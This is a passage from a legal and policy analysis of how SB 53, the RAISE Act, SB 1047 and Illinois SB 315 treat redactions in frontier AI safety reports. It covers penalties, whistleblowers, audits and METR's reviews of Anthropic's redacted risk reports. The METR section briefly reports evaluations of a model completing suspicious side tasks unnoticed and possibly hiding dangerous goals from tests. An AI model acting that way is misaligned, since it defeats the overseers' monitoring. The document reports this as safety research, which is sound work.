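California's preparations have also focused mostly on filing. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Cal OES at first had no official reporting system and gave developers contact details instead. Its web page now links to a portal. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treated the level of detail required in frameworks as a choice for California to make. Until the state decides, developers can't be sure how much they have to write,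 and so how often they need to redact.

### When a bad redaction leads to a penalty

The penalty sections of both laws list the same four failures by a large frontier developer: failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document", making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

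Neither list mentions redactions or the retention duty. A bad redaction therefore leads to a penalty only if it makes the document non-compliant, and neither law defines "compliant". The answer probably depends on what the developer removed and what it told readers:

| What the developer does | Is the published document compliant? |
|---|---|
| Removes required information without a permitted ground | Probably not, because required content is missing |
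| Makes a necessary redaction but doesn't describe it | Probably not, because the description has to be in the document |
| Blacks out material that the law never required | Yes, if the rest is complete and not misleading |
| Makes and describes a proper redaction, then destroys the text after a year | Yes, because the document itself was complete |

The stronger view is that a "compliant" document must satisfy the redaction clause as well as cover the required topics and summaries, because that clause is the developer's only basis for leaving out required information. A developer that omitted the description might argue that "compliant" refers only to the topics and summaries.

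The last row shows a gap in how the retention duty is enforced. Destroying the unredacted text too early breaks the law but doesn't make the published document defective. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had promised in its framework to keep unredacted copies, because it would have broken its own framework.

Other laws may fill the gap, since both acts preserve existing legal remedies. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction and modest penalties against a business practice that breaks another law. New York's section 63(12) allows an injunction against repeated or persistent illegal conduct. These two laws could also apply to frontier developers with too little revenue to face penalties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

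Developers also have a practical reason to keep the unredacted text. Redaction is an exception to the duty to publish, and courts usually expect the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies. A developer that had destroyed the passage would struggle to show that redacting it had been necessary.

The maximum penalty also depends on the number of violations. Thirty unjustified redactions in one report seem to be a single failure to publish a compliant document, so the maximum for a first violation would be $1 million in either state. If the company repeated them in its next report, it could face a total of up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. The New York total assumes that a second violation counts as "subsequent" even if no court has ruled on the first. The act doesn't specify whether it does.

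These amounts are small for the companies involved. Even at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An investigation could worry a company more than the fine, because it might have to show officials a passage it had redacted.

The five-year retention duty could outlast the attorney general's time to sue for SB 53's own penalty. California generally allows one year for a suit to collect a statutory penalty for the state, and New York allows three, although lawyers could dispute when the period starts. Suits under California's Unfair Competition Law can be brought within four years, and suits under New York's section 63(12) within six.

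### Whether anyone else can sue

A reader can't sue a developer under either act for redacting too much. New York's act states that it creates no private right of action. California's provides that a penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) concludes that the California act permits no private suit for non-compliance.

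A Californian might instead try the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private person challenge an unlawful business practice, but only after losing money or property because of it. Suppose a company subscribed to a model because the published report seemed reassuring, then learned that the developer had wrongly redacted a serious defect. The customer could ask for a refund and an order to stop the practice.

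The developer would answer that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general. But in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit of this kind over breaches of a federal banking law that gave customers no right to sue. The court asked whether Congress had barred such suits, and SB 53 reserves only the penalty for the attorney general. Most readers still couldn't show the required loss, because being denied information doesn't normally cost them money.

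Someone suing over an injury might see the redacted text without contesting the redaction. If a model contributed to a cyberattack on a hospital, the hospital could sue for negligence and ask for the unredacted safety report in discovery. A judge could order the developer to produce it under a protective order that kept it from the public. The retention duty makes it more likely that the unredacted report still exists.

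### What a whistleblower could do

An employee who has read the full text is most likely to know when a redaction hides something embarrassing rather than dangerous. SB 53 added sections to California's Labor Code that protect some of these employees.

The protection applies to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but don't have to show that the redaction puts anyone in danger. A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully prevent the report.

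If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and ask the court for attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the employee on the investigation every month.

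These rules don't protect someone who sends redacted material to a newspaper. They also leave out some people who handle redactions, such as a communications editor who blacks out a report but probably isn't responsible for the risk of safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies. The editor still has some protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that covers employees generally when they report suspected violations to a government agency. An outside evaluator isn't an employee, so neither law clearly helps one who has seen the full report.

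The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law protects employees, former employees and some independent contractors who report a suspected violation to a public body. They usually must try to tell the employer first.

Reporting a bad redaction may mean revealing a real trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who discloses one in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee in either state could therefore show the redacted text to the attorney general without liability under trade secret law, if it contained no classified information.

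### Whether this amounts to verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. In a paper opposing the law as a model for federal legislation, it predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and so may reach only "fairly egregious cases". It wants outside auditors to check companies' claims.

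Redactions show this problem especially clearly. Outside experts can criticise a weak test if the developer describes it, but they can't assess a result that has been redacted. A company could give a plausible reason for removing a damaging sentence, and no official would routinely check the reason against the sentence. But the group's account slightly understates the attorney general's ability to investigate. A subpoena doesn't require strong evidence, and the notice that must accompany a redaction shows investigators where to look.

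Supporters of SB 53 describe the arrangement as "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, already used that phrase for the bill's approach. Ziosi and her co-authors argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set detailed rules now, so SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies a way to verify their claims. The evidence this produces can inform later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast.

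This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it doesn't show that anyone verifies redactions. The Carnegie report itself concedes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Its writers also have connections to the people they discuss. One helped lead the expert report behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, and another now works at Cal OES.

The attorneys general may be willing to investigate. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) found that new laws and more funding were helping them open more cases, especially in California and New York. Those cases were mostly about consumer harms in health care and finance, and checking a redacted virology result would need different expertise.

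Regular audits would help only if the auditors could read the unredacted documents. An Illinois law will require independent audits from 2027. Wiener has predicted that audit requirements could return in California under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

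## How did earlier drafts and the Illinois law treat redaction?

Earlier bills let state officials read the full text but didn't require developers to tell the public why they had removed anything. SB 53's clause, which New York now shares, requires developers to explain their redactions to the public but doesn't let state officials read the full text. Illinois acted last, copying that clause and also giving outside auditors the right to read what a developer removes.

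### SB 1047

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the frontier AI framework. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy and send a redacted copy to the attorney general.

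A developer could redact the protocol only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law made confidential. The list didn't mention cybersecurity or national security, so a developer that wanted to hide the settings of its intrusion alarms would have had to argue that publishing them endangered the public or gave away a trade secret. It could often have argued that publication endangered the public, because a thief who stole a dangerous model's weights could strip out its safeguards.

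SB 1047 defined trade secrets by reference to section 3426.1 of the Civil Code, but SB 53 does not define them. The difference is probably small, since a court would likely apply that section to SB 53 anyway.

The removal of the word "reasonably" could matter more. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, required a redaction to be "reasonably necessary", while SB 53 requires it to be "necessary", so a state lawyer could argue that the legislature tightened the test on purpose. That argument is fair but not strong, because SB 1047 never became law and the drafters of SB 53 changed so much else that they may not have thought about this word.

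The main safeguard against bad redactions was that the attorney general could have read the whole protocol on request. California's public records law wouldn't have applied to that copy. The developer would have had to keep the unredacted protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as it offered the model plus five years. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted materials. The attorney general could have requested the auditor's full report.

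Ordinary readers would have got much less, because the redaction clause didn't require a developer to describe or justify its redactions. Developers might also have had a lot to redact, because the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed it, whereas a framework under SB 53 can be more general.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. His veto message didn't criticise the redaction rules or the attorney general's access.

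### The California Report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose principles for regulating frontier models. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended the "trust but verify" approach that Wiener later adopted for SB 53. It also named subjects on which developers disclosed too little, including their security practices and pre-release testing. The report didn't endorse any bill or draft a redaction clause.

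The experts didn't expect companies' own disclosures to be enough, so they also recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, who could reveal information that a developer hadn't published. Yet the report itself relied partly on voluntary disclosures. A California State Senate press release quotes its finding that the companies' own reporting had revealed "concerning capability jumps". If the companies had redacted those results, the experts would have had a weaker basis for their advice. The experts also wanted lawmakers to weigh transparency against security risks, so their recommendations were compatible with some right to redact, but they left its terms to the legislature.

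Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to carry out the report's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis that month called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047.

Between July and September, the legislature cut back what developers had to publish, and so what they might need to redact. Summaries replaced full assessment results, and assessments of internal use became confidential filings. The September analysis from the California State Assembly lists two further changes that matter for redaction:

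- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that the July version had offered them, although a contractor who helps to test a model may well have read the full report.

The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits. Each of these changes made it less likely that anyone would discover or punish an unjustified redaction. The duty to explain redactions survived trade groups' objections and became more important because the other checks were weaker. Anthropic supported the bill, while two other trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

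### The first version of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Gluck. It resembled SB 1047 much more than SB 53. A developer that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models would have had to publish a safety and security protocol "with appropriate redactions".

That phrase sounds permissive, but the act gave it a fairly strict meaning. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a developer could make these redactions only when necessary to:

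- protect public safety, "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks";
- protect trade secrets;
- prevent the release of confidential information, as state or federal law required;
- protect the privacy of employees or customers;
- prevent the release of other information that state or federal law controlled.

The qualification about public safety would have ruled out redactions based on far-fetched dangers. The clause now in force lacks that qualification, but the word "necessary" probably has the same effect.

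The privacy ground was probably meant to let developers redact the names of staff. The protocol had to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, so it might have named them. Today's frameworks have to describe a developer's internal governance, but the developer can use job titles instead of names. Losing the privacy ground should therefore affect developers very little.

Like SB 1047, the act did not include cybersecurity or national security as grounds for redaction. Classified information would have counted as information controlled by federal law. But if a company discovered something dangerous that no official had yet classified, it would have had to rely on the public safety ground to redact it.

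The act also had its own definition of a trade secret, which closely followed the federal one. This definition would have ended the argument over whether New York's courts should apply the older *Restatement of Torts*, and so made it easier for a developer to protect the result of a single test.

These grounds would have let developers withhold little from the state. The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would have received the redacted protocol automatically and could have asked for a fuller copy. The developer could have redacted that copy only as far as federal law required, so it couldn't have withheld a passage just because it contained a trade secret.

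Developers would also have had to keep the full protocol longer, until five years after they stopped deploying a frontier model. If a company published a protocol in 2027 and withdrew its only frontier model in 2031, it would have had to keep the full text until 2036. Under the current clause, it could probably destroy the removed text in 2032 if it never published another version with the same redaction.

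The act also required a developer to keep enough information about its tests and their results for outsiders to repeat the tests. Larkfield, the imaginary company that removed a sentence about its contractor login page, would have had to keep details of the test behind that sentence. An investigator would need those details to check whether the sentence was true.

Developers also could not knowingly make "false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or regarding documents" that the act required. The words "or omissions" would have made it harder to mislead readers by leaving out an alarming fact. The word "regarding" would probably have covered lies about why a developer had redacted something, which the current rule on false statements may not cover. However, the state would have had to prove that the developer acted knowingly.

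The public, by contrast, would have learned little from this version, because developers wouldn't have had to explain their redactions or publish transparency reports about particular models. The bill's text required them to publish only their safety and security protocols, although the sponsors' description on the New York State Senate website said they would also have to publish "risk evaluations".

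An earlier New York State Senate draft would have added an annual independent audit and given the auditor access to unredacted materials. The legislature removed the audit before passing the bill.

### What the March 2026 amendment changed

The amendment replaced nearly all of this with California's approach. It removed the definitions of "appropriate redactions" and of a trade secret, along with privacy as a ground for redaction. Officials lost the right to a fuller copy on request. Developers no longer have to keep records that would let others repeat their tests, and they must keep redacted information for only five years. The amendment also removed the reference to omissions from the rule on false statements. Both maximum penalties shrank to a tenth of their original size: a first violation will cost at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead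 of $30 million.

The amendment also added new requirements. From January 2027, developers will have to describe and justify their redactions, and publish transparency reports as well as frameworks. It added cybersecurity and national security as permitted grounds for redaction. It also gave the DFS office power to make rules, which the office might use to recover some of the access that officials had lost.

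The amendment gave readers more information but made redactions harder for the state to check. A developer's explanation is a weaker safeguard than an official reading the redacted text. But under the first version, officials would have seen that text only if they asked for it, and without explanations they would have had little idea which redactions to question.

Hochul presented the agreement to amend the law mainly as a way to match California. When she signed the first version in December 2025, she said New York was building on California's framework and creating a common benchmark for leading technology states. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, called it a victory over wealthy AI interests that had tried to stop the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law and called for federal legislation.

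### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's redaction clause almost exactly. It has the same five grounds for redaction, the same word "necessary", the same duty to describe and justify a redaction and the same five-year retention period. The large developers it covers must publish frameworks from 1 January 2028.

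Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Its lawmakers seem to have taken the idea from New York's abandoned draft. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, repeats much of New York's audit language word for word. The amendment would have started audits in 2027 and given auditors unredacted materials "as necessary".

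CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Another critic said the audits broke with a principle that three states would follow the same framework.

Edly-Allen filed a second amendment on 19 May, which the Illinois General Assembly also published. It answered some of these complaints, and its audit provisions became law:

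- Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act".

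Auditors will therefore have a legal right to see material that the public can't. A developer can make them read the documents on its premises, forbid them to take notes or copies, and require confidentiality, but it can't use these precautions to refuse access altogether. The right may not cover classified text, which is also exempt from state subpoenas.

Auditors must check compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause, so they also have to consider whether the redactions were proper. If Larkfield were a real company, its auditor could read the redacted sentence and judge whether removing only the name of the login page would have been enough.

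TechNet, an industry group, still objected after the second amendment. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI. Her concern was reasonable, since two competent people could disagree about whether a redaction is necessary. But a developer already has to make that judgement about its own redactions, with an obvious interest in the answer. An independent auditor doesn't share that interest directly, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

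The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law and describe any "material deviations", so the findings might still omit a single unnecessary redaction in a long report.

### How much Illinois officials can see

Illinois officials will get less information than the auditors. A developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act doesn't define "appropriate redactions", a phrase that also appears in New York's draft. The sensible reading is that California's five grounds apply, because the audit report is a document that the developer publishes to comply with the section.

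The draft of 11 May, like New York's draft, let officials request a version of the audit report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The second amendment removed that option. Officials can still request the report, but the developer can redact it as the clause permits for public documents. If the developer made the same redactions in both copies, officials would receive only what was already public.

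The act exempts from the public records law "any unredacted version" of the audit report that the attorney general or the agency possesses, which slightly suggests that lawmakers expected the state to obtain full reports. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might get one through an investigation. Developers must keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model plus five years, much longer than they must keep other redacted information.

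The published audit reports could matter outside Illinois. A developer will probably post one transparency report for all three states. If an Illinois auditor finds that a redaction in it was unnecessary, the attorneys general of California and New York will have a good reason to demand the full text. The developer couldn't easily redact that finding, because the auditor can say a redaction went too far without revealing what it covered.

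The Illinois act also gives developers a financial reason to take the audits seriously. The version that the General Assembly recorded after the state senate passed it sets the same maximum penalties as New York's and extends them to developers that fail to have an audit. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

Developers in Illinois may be able to follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules if the state's emergency management agency approves one. The agency can approve a federal standard only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law modelled on SB 53 alone wouldn't qualify, because SB 53 has no such audit requirement.

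The table compares the rules in date order and groups SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act because their redaction clauses are nearly identical.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Public safety; trade secrets; legally confidential information | Public safety; trade secrets; privacy; information that the law makes confidential or controls | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with the law | Same as SB 53 |
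| Test | "Reasonably necessary" | "Necessary" | "Necessary" | "Necessary" |
| Must the developer justify a redaction publicly? | No | No | Yes, as far as the ground permits | Yes, as far as the ground permits |
| How long must it keep the full text? | While it offers the model, plus five years | While it deploys a frontier model, plus five years | Five years | Five years, but longer for audit reports |
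| Can officials see the full text on request? | Yes | Yes, except where federal law requires redaction | No | No |
| Can an auditor see the full text? | Yes, from 2026 | No audit required | No audit required | Yes, from 2028 |

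## How have developers used the right to redact so far?

In 2026, Anthropic redacted text from at least four reports about the risks of its models. METR, an outside organisation that had also checked the company's redactions in 2025, read the full text of one of them, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The reports are good evidence of how one developer redacts, but Anthropic issued them under its own voluntary policy, so they don't show how it would apply SB 53's redaction clause. New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply until 1 January 2027, so no developer has published anything under it yet.

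### Frameworks and reports since January 2026

The framework dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), which catalogues the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. A document marked "Not checked" may or may not contain redactions.

| Document | Date | Connection with SB 53 | Visible redactions and stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic's framework for SB 53 | Not checked |
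| Anthropic, system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Mentions SB 53 | Not checked |
| Anthropic, Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | Voluntary | Five passages: four for intellectual property, one for public safety |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | February 2026 | Voluntary | At least one whole appendix; ground not checked |
| Anthropic, risk report on Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Voluntary | "Some text", for misuse risk or commercial sensitivity |
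| Anthropic, Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Voluntary | At least one whole incident; ground not checked |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
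| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework appeared almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu treats it as a companion to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, whose second version came out in April 2025. If OpenAI wrote the new document to comply with SB 53, it would have needed another document to comply with the law from January to May.

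Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The company wrote in its announcement that it had endorsed SB 53 because developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It has revised the framework three times since, but Zhu found only the latest version on the company's portal. In that version's changelog, Anthropic notes, for example, that it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in June 2026. Readers can see Anthropic's description of the change but can't check it against the old wording.

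Taking down an old framework isn't a redaction, because the developer hasn't removed anything from the version it now publishes. SB 53 doesn't expressly require developers to keep superseded versions online, but without them an outsider can't check whether a developer has cut a passage.

### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The policy has a section on publishing and redacting risk reports and another on external review, so Anthropic has its own redaction rules alongside California's.

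The report on Opus 4.6 opens with a general notice that gives two reasons for redactions: publishing the full text would "directly" increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal sensitive or proprietary business information without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview uses almost the same notice but omits "directly". Read literally, the new wording would allow redactions where the text is less closely linked to misuse, though Anthropic may not have intended a change.

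The commercial reason differs from SB 53's trade secrets ground because Anthropic weighs the harm to itself against the benefit to the public, a comparison the statute doesn't require. Under SB 53, a developer may redact a trade secret however useful it would be to readers, but it needs another ground to redact other commercial information, even if few readers would care about it.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to documents the law requires, so a redaction that made one of these voluntary reports misleading could violate the ban.

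### What METR found in the full text

METR published two reviews of the sabotage report in March 2026. One covers the 11 February version, and the other covers a revised version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR (2026) recommends the first review because it assesses the report as METR originally received it.

Anthropic had removed five passages from a report of just over 50 pages and marked each one with a footnote, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR considered four things:

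1. the general nature and scope of the redactions;
2. whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly;
3. whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
4. whether any redacted text was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

It largely accepted the reasons, with two reservations. The last column below compares them with SB 53, which METR was not applying.

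| Anthropic's label | METR's view of the content | Nearest ground in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual property protection" (three passages) | Intellectual property | Trade secrets, if the information is secret and valuable enough |
| "Intellectual property protection" (one passage) | Commercially sensitive, but not intellectual property | Perhaps none |
| "Public safety reasons" (one passage) | Public safety and operational security | Public safety, and perhaps the developer's cybersecurity |

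The commercially sensitive passage would be the hardest to defend under the statute. A trade secret is a kind of intellectual property, so if METR was right that the passage contained no intellectual property, the trade secrets ground wouldn't cover it. However, METR wasn't using a legal definition, and a court might disagree.

A footnote containing only "public safety reasons" would also fall short of SB 53's requirement to describe redactions, because it gives a reason but not the kind of information removed.

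METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR treated this as minor, but it could make part of that redaction unlawful under SB 53, since removing less might have been enough. METR repeated all these findings about redactions in its review of the March version.

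This verdict deserves some weight because METR disagreed with Anthropic elsewhere. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind several of the report's claims. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. But readers have to take METR's word about the five passages, and a single review can't show whether Anthropic redacts this carefully in general.

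METR had used the same four criteria for Anthropic's pilot report in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that might later arise under the company's own policy. METR (2025) read the full report and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees.

### Information that was never in the report

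METR also learned things that Anthropic had left out of the sabotage report without redacting them. The company answered more than two dozen of its questions in private. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the answers, but some of them affected its review:

- **Training tasks.** Anthropic had used one of its models to check whether the tasks it trained Opus 4.6 on might encourage a model to seek power. The public report mentions that the check failed to run on a small minority of them. Anthropic told METR that the figure was 4%, described a basic human review of those tasks and shared the results of further checks. METR then downgraded its objection from "significant" to "minor".
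- **Hidden side tasks.** Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.
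- **Differences between models.** In the public report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to be reassuring. Partly because of what Anthropic told it about changes in scale and training, METR thought the differences were too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance.

By contrast, METR wrote that the redacted text did not greatly influence its conclusions. In this report, what Anthropic omitted seems to have mattered at least as much as what it redacted. SB 53's redaction clause wouldn't have helped readers even if the report had been a required document, because the clause covers only information that a developer redacts. The outside review did help, because METR published the 4% figure and the doubts about the side-task experiments.

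### The Risk Reports of February and August 2026

METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report. METR gave no opinion on the report's redacted appendix.

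The section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR did not review whether the company was right to exclude it. The most important item was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In the report, Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested it did, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question.

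METR considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate for that reason and expected the company to correct it. Nothing was visibly missing, so no redaction mark would have alerted readers to the problem. A mistake about one respondent may not be "materially" misleading under SB 53, but only someone with the underlying evidence is likely to find it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR based its conclusion instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research.

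Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future, which would make METR's reviews more independent.

Anthropic's next regular Risk Report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic redacted one incident in full. The company also published three criticisms that its own model, Claude, generated about the report. One was that the redacted incident was among the most informative about model alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

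If Claude was right about the abstracted version, the full redaction would probably have failed SB 53's necessity test. Claude isn't an independent reviewer, and it could be wrong about what is safe to publish. But Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair, which makes the one about the redaction harder to dismiss. Anthropic also said that more detail on the first two criticisms would have been worthwhile if it had more time, and the redaction appears to have been the third.

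### How much the frameworks contain

METR has not done a comparable review of the other developers' frameworks, but researchers have measured how much those documents commit the companies to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published each company's score on every criterion with quotations and reasons.

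Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already found among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

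Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important decisions like pausing development.

These scores don't measure compliance with SB 53, which lets developers choose their own approach and doesn't require most of the 65 practices. They also can't show how much a company redacted, because a framework could score low either for never setting a risk tolerance or for setting it in a redacted paragraph. If redactions are rare in frameworks, the vague language may be one reason, since a company that promises only to act "as appropriate" has written little that it would need to redact. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that the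 scoring involved judgement.

### Changes that developers don't announce

Zhu's September 2026 study came closer to measuring redaction. It examined what happens to commitments when a company replaces one version of its framework with another. Seven of the twelve developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one.

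Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggered it or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change and its direction. A change was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it.

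The main measure is the *silent revision rate*, which Zhu calculated in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account from the company. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, was 30%. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of them.

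The revisions the larger developers published in 2026 varied widely. The table leaves out four small revisions to Anthropic's policy, for which the company published full marked-up comparisons.

| New version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
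| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 44 | No account | No account |

Some of these changes reduced what outsiders could expect. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and didn't mention this in its account of version 3.0. Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned only an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review once a year, which may have helped lead Microsoft to loosen its voluntary schedule.

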